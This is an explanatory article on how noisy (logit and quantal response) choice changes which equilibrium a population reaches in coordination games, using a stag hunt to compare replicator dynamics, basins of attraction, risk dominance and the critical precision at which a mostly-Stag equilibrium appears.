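# How Noisy Choice Changes Which Equilibrium a Population Reaches in Coordination Games

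## Coordination games, noisy choice, and what it means to reach an equilibrium

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other. Examples include drivers choosing a side of the road and companies choosing a common file format. Such a game has at least two strict Nash equilibria, which are combinations of actions from which any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. The definition of equilibrium therefore gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

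Evolutionary game theory treats reaching an equilibrium as a question about populations. Many players meet at random and occasionally reconsider their actions, and the theory describes how the mix of actions changes over time. The idea is as old as Nash equilibrium. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) quotes John Nash's doctoral thesis, which described populations of participants who learn from experience which strategies do well. Nash expected them to reach only "some sort of approximate equilibrium", because their information and their use of it would be imperfect.

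When players sometimes choose the worse action, their mistakes shift the equilibria and, over a long enough time, can move a population from one equilibrium to another.

### A stag hunt

For example, two hunters might each choose between Stag and Hare. Catching a stag takes two people, but anyone can catch a hare alone.

| Own action | Payoff if the other plays Stag | Payoff if the other plays Hare |
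|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Now put a large population in place of the two hunters, and let x be the share of it that plays Stag. Against a randomly drawn opponent, Stag earns 5x on average and Hare earns 3. The payoff advantage of Stag is therefore

5x − 3.

If everyone plays Stag, the advantage is 2, so a lone deviator loses 2. If everyone plays Hare, the advantage is −3, so a lone deviator loses 3. Both states are therefore strict Nash equilibria. At x = 0.6 the advantage is zero, so nobody gains by switching and the population is in a mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium is unstable because Stag becomes the better action if slightly more than 60% play Stag, and Hare does if slightly less than 60% play Stag.

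The same arithmetic works for any symmetric two-action game. Let a and b be the payoffs of the first action against the first and second actions, and let c and d be the corresponding payoffs of the second action. If the opponent plays the first action with probability x, the advantage of the first action is x(a − c + d − b) + b − d (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). The game is a coordination game when a > c and d > b, and its mixed equilibrium is at x = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

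All Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it pays everyone 5 instead of 3, while all Hare is risk-dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone, which is 2 × 2 = 4 at all Stag and 3 × 3 = 9 at all Hare. In symmetric games, this test reduces to comparing a − c with d − b (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026, *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*). An equivalent test is which action pays more on average if the opponent is equally likely to play either one. Stag then earns 2.5 and Hare earns 3.

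Risk dominance is different from safety, although Hare is both risk-dominant and safe in this game. Hare guarantees 3, which makes it the maximin action, the one with the best worst case. If a hare were worth 2 instead of 3, Hare would still be the maximin action, but a player who deviated alone would lose 3 at all Stag and only 2 at all Hare. Stag would then be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

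### Choosing the better action more often, but not always

A quantal response is a choice rule that gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Goeree and colleagues trace the idea to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was more intense. People were usually right when the difference was large and erratic when it was small. Under R. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule, an action's probability is its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. In the stag hunt with x = 0.8, Stag earns 4 and Hare 3, so the probability of Stag is 4/7, or 57%. One flaw of the rule is that adding 10 to every payoff would lower this probability to 14/27, or 52%, even though it changes nothing strategically. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative.

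The logit choice rule has neither defect, and it follows from a simple story about errors. Suppose a player perceives each payoff with a random disturbance, ε_S for Stag and ε_H for Hare, divided by a number λ that measures how small the disturbances are. Write Δ for the true payoff advantage of Stag. The player chooses Stag when the perceived payoff of Stag is higher, which happens exactly when

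ε_H < ε_S + λΔ.

Let the two disturbances be independent draws from the extreme value distribution, in which a draw falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). Fix ε_S for a moment and write u for exp(−ε_S). The chance that ε_H is small enough is then exp(−u·exp(−λΔ)). Under this distribution u itself has density exp(−u) on the positive numbers, so averaging over u means integrating exp(−u(1 + exp(−λΔ))) from zero to infinity. The result is

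Probability of Stag = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)).

This is the logit rule for two actions. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the exponential of λ times Stag's payoff gives the general form, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Normally distributed disturbances would give a similar S-shaped curve, the probit, which has a less simple formula.

The parameter λ is the precision. At λ = 0 players toss a coin, and as λ grows without limit they always choose the better action. In a population where everyone else plays Stag, the advantage of Stag is 2, and a player chooses it with the following probabilities:

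| Precision λ | Probability of Stag | Probability of the error (Hare) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

Under logit choice, players make an error less often when it loses them more payoff, which explains much of how logit choice affects coordination games. At λ = 1, a player errs 12% of the time when everyone else plays Stag, where an error lowers the player's payoff by 2, but only 5% of the time when everyone else plays Hare, where it lowers the payoff by 3. Players therefore deviate less often from the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone plays Hare.

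A value of λ can only be interpreted with the payoff scale. If the payoffs above are in dollars, λ = 2 describes the same behaviour as λ = 0.02 with payoffs in cents. Many papers write β for λ, or 1/T by analogy with temperature in physics. Mohammadi and colleagues instead write η for the noise level 1/λ and use β for the players' attitude to risk. A reader who takes their β for precision will misread their results.

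### Logit equilibrium

So far x has been given. But if everyone chooses by the logit rule, their choices produce a new x, and the question is whether it matches the old one. A logit equilibrium is a state that reproduces itself in this way. In the stag hunt it is any x that solves

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(5x − 3))).

When λ = 2, all Stag is no longer an equilibrium, because players facing it choose Stag only 98.2% of the time. That small drop makes Stag slightly less attractive, so the share choosing it falls a little further and settles at x = 0.978, where Stag's advantage is 1.89 and the logit rule gives a 97.8% probability of choosing Stag. The equation can have other solutions at the same λ, including one close to all Hare.

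In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium, a general concept whose standard form is logit equilibrium. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists and fitted the model to data from several experiments. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) objected that the general concept has no empirical content, because it can match any behaviour in any game if the payoff disturbances are chosen freely. Goeree and colleagues accept this result but reply that it requires disturbances that differ systematically between actions. If the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, actions with equal payoffs must be chosen with equal probability.

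That restriction rules out some values of x in the stag hunt. If 55% of players chose Stag, its advantage would be negative, so each player would choose it less than half the time, which contradicts the 55%. The same argument excludes every x from 0.5 to 0.6, for any positive precision and for both probit and logit.

Work on populations developed separately. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced continual random shocks into evolutionary game theory and defined stability under them. In Lawrence Blume's 1993 paper, players interact with their neighbours and occasionally revise their actions, choosing with logit probabilities based on what others are currently doing. In the same year, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and H. Peyton Young, in separate work, studied rare mistakes whose probability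 does not depend on how much payoff they lose. According to Blume's survey, these early models all favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action coordination games.

### Three meanings of "reaching" an equilibrium

That agreement has encouraged people to use "noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium" for several different claims. The stag hunt at λ = 2 is enough to distinguish them.

Where a large population settles depends on where it starts, and noise moves the line between starts that lead to Stag and starts that lead to Hare. With very many players, individual errors average out and x follows a predictable path. Under logit dynamics, in which revising players use the logit rule, a population that starts at 80% Stag climbs to 97.8% and stays there, while one that starts at 65% slides to almost all Hare. Stag is still the better action at 65%, but its advantage is only 0.25, so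 revising players choose it just 62% of the time and its share falls.

When precision λ rises gradually from zero, we don't need to specify a starting point, because at λ = 0 everyone chooses at random and x must be 0.5. Raising λ then traces a continuous path of logit equilibria, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt it leads to all Hare, because x falls below 0.5 as soon as λ rises and no logit equilibrium lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, interprets the rise in λ as learning, and points out that estimates of λ usually went up as experimental subjects gained experience. The path is therefore a plausible history for beginners who don't yet know how to play, but not for a population that already has a convention.

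For a finite population, reaching an equilibrium can mean spending most of the time near it in the very long run. Every so often, enough errors coincide to push the population over the dividing line, so the starting point doesn't affect the long-run share of time spent in each state. A hundred players using the logit rule at λ = 2 would spend almost all of their time near all Hare, even if they began at all Stag. The states that keep a positive share of the time as noise vanishes are called stochastically stable. Foster and Young stressed that this kind of stability differs from being an attractor of a dynamic without shocks. All Stag, for example, attracts nearby states, but the population hardly ever visits it in the long run.

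So with the same game and the same level of noise, a population starting at 80% Stag settles on Stag, while the answer to the other two questions is Hare. The difference is easy to miss in symmetric two-action games, because the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it. Under replicator dynamics, the standard model without errors, Hare's basin covers 60% of the possible states in the stag hunt, so a population that starts at random is also more likely to end at Hare. Zhang notes that the link between risk dominance and basin size fails in more general games, and that the path of quantal response equilibria does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium either.

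Researchers have disagreed about how well the predictable path of a large population approximates the behaviour of a finite one. Blume calls the usual justification, that a stochastic model simply becomes this path when numbers are large, "ill-founded". Benaïm and Weibull (2003) studied how good the approximation is. Its accuracy depends on the order in which population size and time grow. Over any fixed period, a large enough population stays close to the predictable path and remains at Stag if it started well inside Stag's basin, but a population of fixed size eventually leaves Stag if given unlimited time. Which result applies to a given case depends on how long the population takes to leave.

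### Three measures of success

Claims that noise "helps" or "hurts" coordination are similarly ambiguous because they can refer to different measures. One is the chance that two randomly matched players choose the same action, which is x² + (1 − x)². Another is the share playing the payoff-dominant action, x. A third is the average payoff, 5x² + 3(1 − x).

| Share playing Stag | Chance of choosing alike | Average payoff |
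|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 30% | 58% | 2.55 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.75 |
| 60% | 52% | 3.00 |
| 90% | 82% | 4.35 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.00 |

The measures move in different directions over much of the range. An increase in the share playing Stag from zero to 30% is progress on that measure, but it makes mismatches common and lowers the average payoff to its minimum. Between 30% and 50%, the average payoff recovers while matching continues to get worse. At all Hare, coordination is perfect but everyone is stuck with the inferior outcome, and the average payoff exceeds that level only when more than 60% play Stag.

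The chance that two players choose alike can be calculated from x alone only if opponents meet at random. When players interact with neighbours, their choices become correlated, and two populations with the same x can have very different rates of mismatch. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, therefore derive choice probabilities, the correlation between distant players' strategies, and expected utility separately.

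The average payoff counts only the payoffs in the table, which is correct if the disturbances are misperceptions. If they are real differences in taste that the observer cannot see, some of the hunters who chose Hare among Stag players preferred it that day, and the average understates how well the population is doing.

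## The standard answer without choice errors: replicator dynamics

To judge what errors change, one needs to know where the population would go without them. The standard model for this is replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection. An action's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In the stag hunt, Stag earns 5x and the average is 5x² + 3(1 − x). The difference is (1 − x)(5x − 3), so

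dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3).

The same equation can describe learning. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) derive it in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* from a rule of imitation. Each player occasionally looks at another player chosen at random and, if that player's action pays more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Players never copy a worse action, so this is imitation without errors. When 70% play Stag, for example, Hare players who look at a Stag player sometimes switch, but Stag players who look at a Hare player never do. Comparisons between a Stag player and a Hare player occur in proportion to x(1 − x), and the switching probability is proportional to 5x − 3. The product of these two terms gives the equation above, up to the unit of time.

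The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both actions are present, so the sign of 5x − 3 determines the direction of change. A population that starts above 60% Stag goes to all Stag, and one that starts below 60% goes to all Hare. The unstable mixed equilibrium at 60% separates the two basins of attraction, so predicting which equilibrium the population reaches requires knowing its starting share of Stag.

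A population that starts at 65% Stag climbs to all Stag under replicator dynamics but slides to almost all Hare under logit dynamics at λ = 2. The logit rule sets the log-odds of choosing Stag equal to λ times Stag's current payoff advantage over Hare, so a small advantage produces only a weak preference. In replicator dynamics, the log-odds of Stag's share, ln(x/(1 − x)), rise at a rate equal to the current advantage, so even a small advantage keeps increasing the share, which in turn increases the advantage.

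Only the losses from deviating matter for these paths. In the example game in *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium*, each player gets 4 when both choose the first action and 3 when both choose the second. A player who chooses the first action alone gets 0, and the partner gets 2. These payoffs differ from those of the stag hunt, but a lone deviator again loses 2 at one equilibrium and 3 at the other, so the replicator equation is the same. Doubling every payoff would double the speed without changing the basins of attraction, whereas under logit choice it would change them.

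The basins of a symmetric two-action game also don't depend on the exact form of the equation. Any dynamic in which the action with the higher expected payoff always spreads has the same dividing line at 0.6. A model can move that line only if it lets the action with the lower expected payoff under random matching spread in some states. Logit dynamics does this, and so does the dynamic proposed in *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium*, which gives the payoff-dominant action a much larger basin than the other action.

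### Two ways to get a single answer

Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, study two ways to remove the dependence on a starting point. The first is to start at the centre, where every action has an equal share, and choose the equilibrium the population reaches from there, which they call centroid dominant. The second is to choose the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, which they call basin dominant.

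In the stag hunt, both methods select Hare, because the centre, x = 0.5, lies inside Hare's larger basin. The two methods agree in every symmetric two-action coordination game, because the larger basin always contains the centre. The action they select is also risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to an opponent who tosses a coin. This is the second action if the mixed equilibrium is above one half and the first if it is below.

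The path from the centre suits players who initially have no idea what to do, while the size of a basin is a probability only if every initial state is equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, make the second assumption explicit. They average over equilibria in proportion to the size of their basins, rather than judging a game by its best or worst equilibrium, and note that any other distribution of starts could replace the uniform one. In the stag hunt this average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8.

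Panageas and Piliouras found that the average can be close to the best outcome even when the worst equilibrium is very bad. In one class of games, two players get 1 each for matching on one action, w each for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. The best equilibrium's payoff can be arbitrarily many times the worst's, but it is never more than 1.21 times the average. These games are favourable cases because the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant and so has the larger basin. In the stag hunt, the ratio of the best payoff to the average is 5/3.8, or 1.32.

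A third way to get a single prediction is to spread the population over space. Hofbauer's lecture slides *Equilibrium Selection* describe players along a line who interact locally and migrate at random. If everyone far to the left plays Hare and everyone far to the right plays Stag, the sign of the integral of x(1 − x)(5x − 3) from 0 to 1 determines which way the boundary between them moves. The integral is −1/12, so Hare advances and eventually takes over at every point. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant action always takes over in this way.

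### Two populations with different stakes

Many coordination games have two roles, such as buyer and seller, with a separate population in each. Players meet only members of the other population. Let x now be the share of the first population that plays its first action, and y the corresponding share of the second. Each player earns more by matching the other's action than by not matching it, so (1, 1) and (0, 0) are strict equilibria.

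Three numbers are enough to describe such a game for replicator dynamics. The first population is indifferent between its actions when y = q, and the second is indifferent when x = p, so the mixed equilibrium is (p, q). The third number, c, is the relative payoff scale of the second population. To find it, add a player's losses from deviating alone at the two equilibria, and divide the sum for the second population by the sum for the first. (This c is unrelated to the payoff c in the general formula for symmetric games.) With a suitable unit of time, the equations that Zhang uses are

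dx/dt = x(1 − x)(y − q)

dy/dt = c·y(1 − y)(x − p).

A lone deviator from the first population loses 1 − q at (1, 1) and q at (0, 0). A lone deviator from the second loses c(1 − p) and cp, respectively. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two populations' losses is risk-dominant, so (1, 1) is risk-dominant when (1 − q)(1 − p) > qp, which simplifies to p + q < 1. The payoff scale c cancels from this condition, but in the equations of motion it still sets how fast the second population adjusts relative to the first.

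### Finding the curve between the basins

With one population, the basins meet at a point. With two, the states form a square and the basins meet along a curve that runs from one corner, (0, 1), through the mixed equilibrium to the opposite corner, (1, 0). To find it, multiply the first equation by c(x − p)/(x(1 − x)) and the second by (y − q)/(y(1 − y)). Both right-hand sides become c(x − p)(y − q), so

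c(x − p)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt = (y − q)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt.

Each side is the time derivative of a function of one variable. On the left, for example, (x − p)/(x(1 − x)) is the derivative of −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). The difference between the two functions therefore never changes along a path. It has a convenient form in terms of relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

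K(p, x) = p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x)).

K(p, x) is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. The conserved quantity is

V = c·K(p, x) − K(q, y).

V is constant along each path and zero at the mixed equilibrium, so it is zero on every path that leads there. The dividing curve consists of the states where c·K(p, x) = K(q, y) and one population is above its equilibrium share while the other is below. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the conserved quantity for a wider class of games. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) proves that an equivalent quantity determines both basins exactly in every two-action coordination game.

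When x starts above p and y starts below q, the sign of V determines which equilibrium the populations reach. At first x falls and y rises, so the outcome depends on which reaches its threshold first. If y reaches q while x is still above p, K(q, y) is zero at the crossing and V is positive. Both shares then rise to (1, 1). If x falls to p first, K(p, x) is zero, V is negative, and both shares fall to (0, 0). Since V is constant, it has the same sign at the start as at the crossing.

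The basin sizes in the stag hunt depend on whether one population or two separate populations are playing. With two, p = q = 0.6 and c = 1, and the basin of all Hare covers about 64.5% of the square, compared with 60% of the line for a single population. Panageas and Piliouras calculated Hare's basin exactly for a similar two-population stag hunt, in which two thirds of each population play Stag at the mixed equilibrium. That basin is (9 + 2√3π)/27, or 73.6%.

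### When the selected equilibrium flips

For the path from the centre, set x and y to one half. Write D(p) for K(p, ½), the relative entropy of p from one half:

D(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

When p is below ½ and q is above ½, the path from the centre reaches (1, 1) exactly when

c·D(p) > D(q).

If p is above ½ and q is below it, the inequality reverses. If both are below ½, both shares rise from the centre and the population reaches (1, 1) whatever c is. If both are above ½, it reaches (0, 0).

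Zhang's example has p = 0.3 and q = 0.6. A member of the first population could, for instance, earn 4 at (1, 1), 6 at (0, 0), and 0 for any mismatch. The second population prefers (1, 1), and c determines the size of its payoffs. D(0.3) is 0.0823 and D(0.6) is 0.0201.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second population's payoff at (1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Second population's payoff at (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
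| Product of deviation losses at (1, 1) | 14 | 2.8 |
| Product of deviation losses at (0, 0) | 9 | 1.8 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| c·D(p), to compare with D(q) = 0.0201 | 0.0411 | 0.0082 |
| Path from the centre leads to | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Share of states in the basin of (1, 1) | 54% | 47% |

When c = 0.5, the first population initially moves away from its first action, and x falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. By then y has risen to 0.6, so x starts to rise again and both populations go to (1, 1). When c = 0.1, the second population adjusts too slowly for y to reach 0.6. When x falls to 0.3, y is only about 0.52, and the second population also turns towards its second action. The path from the centre changes destination at c = D(0.6)/D(0.3), or about 0.245.

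Near the middle of the square, D(p) is approximately 2(½ − p)², so the condition simplifies to √c·(½ − p) > q − ½. In the example, this approximation puts the change at c = 0.25, very close to the exact value.

### How centre, basin and risk dominance are related

When c = 1, all three criteria agree. D has the same value at q and 1 − q, so for p below ½ and q above it, D(p) > D(q) means that p is further from one half than q is, which is the same as p + q < 1. For other values of c, Zhang and Hofbauer prove two results:

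- If an equilibrium is both risk-dominant and centroid dominant, it has the larger basin.
- The equilibrium with the larger basin is risk-dominant, centroid dominant or both.

Apart from ties, the second result follows from the first. If the equilibrium with the larger basin were neither risk-dominant nor centroid dominant, the other equilibrium would be both, so by the first result it would have the larger basin instead.

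The proof compares three boundaries in the plane of p and q values. For a fixed c, each criterion selects (1, 1) below its boundary and (0, 0) above it. The boundary for risk dominance is the line p + q = 1. The boundary for the path from the centre is the curve c·D(p) = D(q), restricted to cases where p and q lie on opposite sides of one half. Zhang shows that the boundary for basin size, which has no known explicit formula, always lies between these two.

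In a two-action game, if risk dominance and the path from the centre pick the same equilibrium, there is no need to compute the area of its basin. If they pick different equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which basin is larger. In Zhang's numerical results, the boundary for basin size is very close to the boundary for the path from the centre, so the centroid-dominant equilibrium is the better guess. Zhang and Hofbauer's *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016) shows that following quantal response equilibria as noise vanishes does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium either.

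The role of c raises an objection to using replicator dynamics for equilibrium selection. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number can change which equilibrium is selected, although in ordinary game theory it changes nothing, since that player's best replies stay the same. In Hofbauer's slides, the question "meaning of payoffs?" appears directly under the two-population equations. Reproductive success provides a common unit, but if payoffs are money or satisfaction, the modeller needs a reason to suppose that one unit produces the same rate of switching in both populations.

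We can also treat c as the second population's relative speed, since more frequent revision by that population has the same effect on the equations as larger payoffs. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in mutualism, where two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The opposite happens in the example above, where at c = 0.1 the faster first population ends at (0, 0) and earns 6 instead of 4.

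The two findings are compatible because paths depend on deviation losses, not on how much each equilibrium pays. If the first population received an extra 5 whenever its opponent played the first action, every path would stay the same, but the first population would now earn 9 at (1, 1) and 6 at (0, 0). Its speed would then take it to the equilibrium where it earns less. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) extends the analysis to interactions among more than two individuals and finds that larger groups can cancel or reverse the slower species' advantage, because they change the position and shape of the curve between the basins.

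### More players or more actions

*Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives a counterexample showing that, even in symmetric games, risk dominance and having the larger basin are not equivalent when more than two players interact at once. The payoff advantage is then no longer a straight line in x, so we can't always tell from its value at one half which side of one half the mixed equilibrium is on.

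With three or more actions, the exact calculation of basins generally fails too. Hirota extends the conserved quantity to larger two-player games, where a positive value is sufficient for convergence to the chosen equilibrium but a negative value is inconclusive. Hirota tested this condition on 100 random games of each size, with 2,000 starting states per game. For two actions, it identified the entire basin. For three actions, the basin covered 83% of starting states on average, and the basic condition identified 48%. For six actions, the basin still covered 57%, but the condition identified only 0.1%.

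With three actions, the equilibrium a population reaches can also depend on which error-free dynamic it follows. Under best-response dynamics, revising players switch to the currently best action instead of imitating one another. This gives the same basins as replicator dynamics in symmetric two-action games. But in *Basins of Attraction*, Golman and Page (2010) constructed symmetric three-action games in which the two dynamics lead to different equilibria from nearly every starting state.

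## Finding the equilibria at a given precision, and why more precision can hurt

Under logit dynamics, players reconsider their actions at random moments and then apply the logit rule to the current state of the population. Let one unit of time be the average gap between a player's revisions. Among the players revising at any moment, a share x were playing Stag, and the logit rule gives the share that choose it now. The difference between the two is the rate of change:

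dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5x − 3))) − x.

The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits this model to Fudenberg and Levine (1998). The model's rest points, where dx/dt is zero, are exactly the logit equilibria.

### Solving for the rest points

The easiest way to see the rest points is to plot the logit response against x and add the diagonal. Stag's share rises where the response curve lies above the diagonal and falls where it lies below. At λ = 1, the response is 5% when nobody plays Stag, 50% when 60% do and 88% when everyone does, and the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at x = 0.064. At λ = 2, the responses are 0.2%, 50% and 98%, and the steeper curve crosses the diagonal three times.

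To get numbers, take log-odds on both sides of the equilibrium condition, which gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(5x − 3). No formula in elementary functions gives x from λ, but the reverse is easy:

λ = ln(x/(1 − x)) / (5x − 3).

For any share of Stag above 60%, this is the precision at which that share is an equilibrium.

| Share playing Stag | Precision at which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 65% | 2.48 |
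| 70% | 1.69 |
| 75% | 1.46 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 82.4% | 1.378 |
| 85% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.46 |
| 95% | 1.68 |
| 98% | 2.05 |

The precision falls to a minimum of 1.378 and then rises. Below that critical precision, no equilibrium has more than 60% playing Stag. Above it, two equilibria do, such as 75% and 90% at λ = 1.46. There is also one equilibrium below 50% at every positive λ, because the formula gives every positive precision as x falls from 50% towards zero.

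At the critical precision, the response curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope of the logit response at an equilibrium is 5λx(1 − x), which gives the tangency condition λ = 1/(5x(1 − x)). Combining this with the equilibrium condition leaves one equation in x:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (x − 0.6)/(x(1 − x)).

Its only solution is x = 0.824, and substituting that back gives λ = 1.378.

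The slope also determines stability. A small deviation from an equilibrium produces a smaller response and dies out if the slope there is below 1, but grows if the slope is above 1. The lowest and highest equilibria are therefore stable and the middle one is unstable.

### How noise moves the line between the basins

The unstable equilibrium separates the starting states that lead to Stag from those that lead to Hare, as the mixed equilibrium does under replicator dynamics.

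| Precision λ | Mostly-Hare equilibrium | Boundary between basins | Mostly-Stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.7% | none | none |
| 1 | 6.4% | none | none |
| 1.378 | 1.8% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 73.8% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 67.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 63.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 62.0% | almost 100% |
| Replicator dynamics | 0% | 60.0% | 100% |

The boundary lies above 60% because at 60% the two actions pay the same, so only half of revising players choose Stag and the share falls. A share of 67% sustains itself only if Stag's payoff advantage is large enough that 67% of revising players choose it. At λ = 2, that advantage is 0.36.

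Noise can affect the boundary even when errors are too rare to notice. At the mostly-Stag equilibrium, the error rate is roughly exp(−2λ), or about one choice in 22,000 at λ = 5. The distance between the boundary and 60% shrinks much more slowly, roughly as 0.08/λ, and is still two percentage points at λ = 5. Observing hardly any errors in an established convention therefore doesn't show that the replicator boundary applies.

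Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, compared logit and replicator dynamics for all symmetric two-action games. In their simulations, the logit equilibria moved steadily towards the Nash equilibria as precision rose, and they left the proof to future work. In coordination games, differentiating the equilibrium condition is enough. In the stag hunt, an equilibrium moves with λ at the rate

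(5x − 3)x(1 − x) / (1 − 5λx(1 − x)).

The denominator is positive at the two stable equilibria and negative at the unstable one, which is the boundary between them. As precision increases, the mostly-Stag equilibrium therefore rises towards 100%, the mostly-Hare equilibrium falls towards 0%, and the boundary falls towards 60%.

### What sets the critical precision

The critical precision depends on the size of the payoffs and on how far the game is from a tie between its two equilibria. If a hare were worth 2.5 instead of 3, neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant and the critical precision would be 0.8. If a hare were worth 4, it would be 3.92. The more strongly Hare is favoured, the more accurately players must choose for a mostly-Stag population to sustain itself.

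In the tied game, the mixed equilibrium of one half is a logit equilibrium at every precision. At λ = 0.8 it becomes unstable and two stable equilibria branch off from it, one on each side, in a pitchfork bifurcation. In the original stag hunt, the two new equilibria appear together at 82.4%, far from the existing one, in a saddle-node bifurcation. Gavin and colleagues use "pitchfork" for both cases, but by their theorem the number of equilibria goes directly from one to three only when there is a tie. Without a tie, there are exactly two at the critical precision, which their implicit formula gives as 1.378 for the stag hunt.

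*Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2019) gives a threshold for the tied game that also applies to other distributions of payoff disturbances. It shows that quantal response equilibria in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone solve the Curie–Weiss equation, which physicists use to model magnets. In the stag hunt with a hare worth 2.5, extra equilibria appear when 5f(0) exceeds 1, where f(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two payoff disturbances. Logit disturbances have f(0) = λ/4, so the threshold is again λ = 0.8.

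In logit dynamics, the size of payoffs sets the noise level (*Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, 2010), so the critical precision is inversely proportional to the payoff scale. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use a stag hunt that pays 3 for two Stags, 2 for Hare against Stag, 1.5 for two Hares and 0 for a lone Stag. Stag's advantage is then 2.5x − 1.5, half that in the running example, so the critical precision doubles to 2.76. At λ = 2, a population could sustain Stag in the running example but not in this one.

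### When more precision makes things worse

Suppose everyone initially plays Stag and the population then follows logit dynamics at a fixed λ. The table shows where the population ends up for different values of λ. Each row is a separate run.

| Precision λ | Final share playing Stag | Chance of choosing alike | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.75 |
| 0.56 | 30% | 58% | 2.55 |
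| 0.88 | 10% | 82% | 2.75 |
| just below 1.378 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 2.95 |
| just above 1.378 | 82.4% | 71% | 3.92 |
| 1.5 | 91.2% | 84% | 4.42 |
| 2 | 97.8% | 96% | 4.85 |

Up to the critical value of λ, more precise players choose Stag less often. Players who toss coins play it half the time, while players with λ = 1.37 almost never do. The more precise players are responding more accurately to a population in which Stag has a lower payoff than Hare, and every switch to Hare lowers Stag's payoff further. Once λ passes the critical value, enough players stick with Stag to keep it the better action, and its final share jumps from 1.8% to 82.4%.

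The jump raises the average payoff by about a third, but it also raises the chance that two randomly matched players choose differently, from 3.5% just below the critical value to 29% just above it. That chance does not fall back to 3.5% until λ reaches 2.10.

The average payoff also falls as precision first rises, from 2.75 at λ = 0 to 2.55 at λ = 0.56, although players choose the better action more often. If x is the share playing Stag, a player who switches from Stag to Hare gains 3 − 5x but lowers the others' payoffs by a total of 5x. The average payoff therefore changes at the rate 3 − 10x as players move to Hare. It falls while more than 30% play Stag and rises once fewer than 30% do, but it does not return to its level under random choice until λ = 0.88.

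This second effect doesn't require everyone to start by playing Stag. A population that starts below the boundary always ends at the mostly-Hare equilibrium, so its average payoff dips in the same way and then rises towards 3 without reaching it.

Just below the critical precision, a population can also be very slow to leave Stag. At λ = 1.37 there is no mostly-Stag equilibrium, but near 82% Stag the response curve passes only 0.00135 below the diagonal. A population that starts at all Stag takes about 50 units of time to fall from 95% to 60% Stag, and each player revises around 50 times on average in that period. For most of it, the population would look settled.

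### Can noise beat the best equilibrium?

In the stag hunt, no amount of noise produces a higher average payoff than everyone playing Stag. Likewise, in every symmetric two-action coordination game with a single population, the average payoff is highest when everyone plays the same action, because its x² coefficient, a − c + d − b, is positive. The right level of noise can help such a population reach the better equilibrium, but noise always lowers the average payoff once the population is there.

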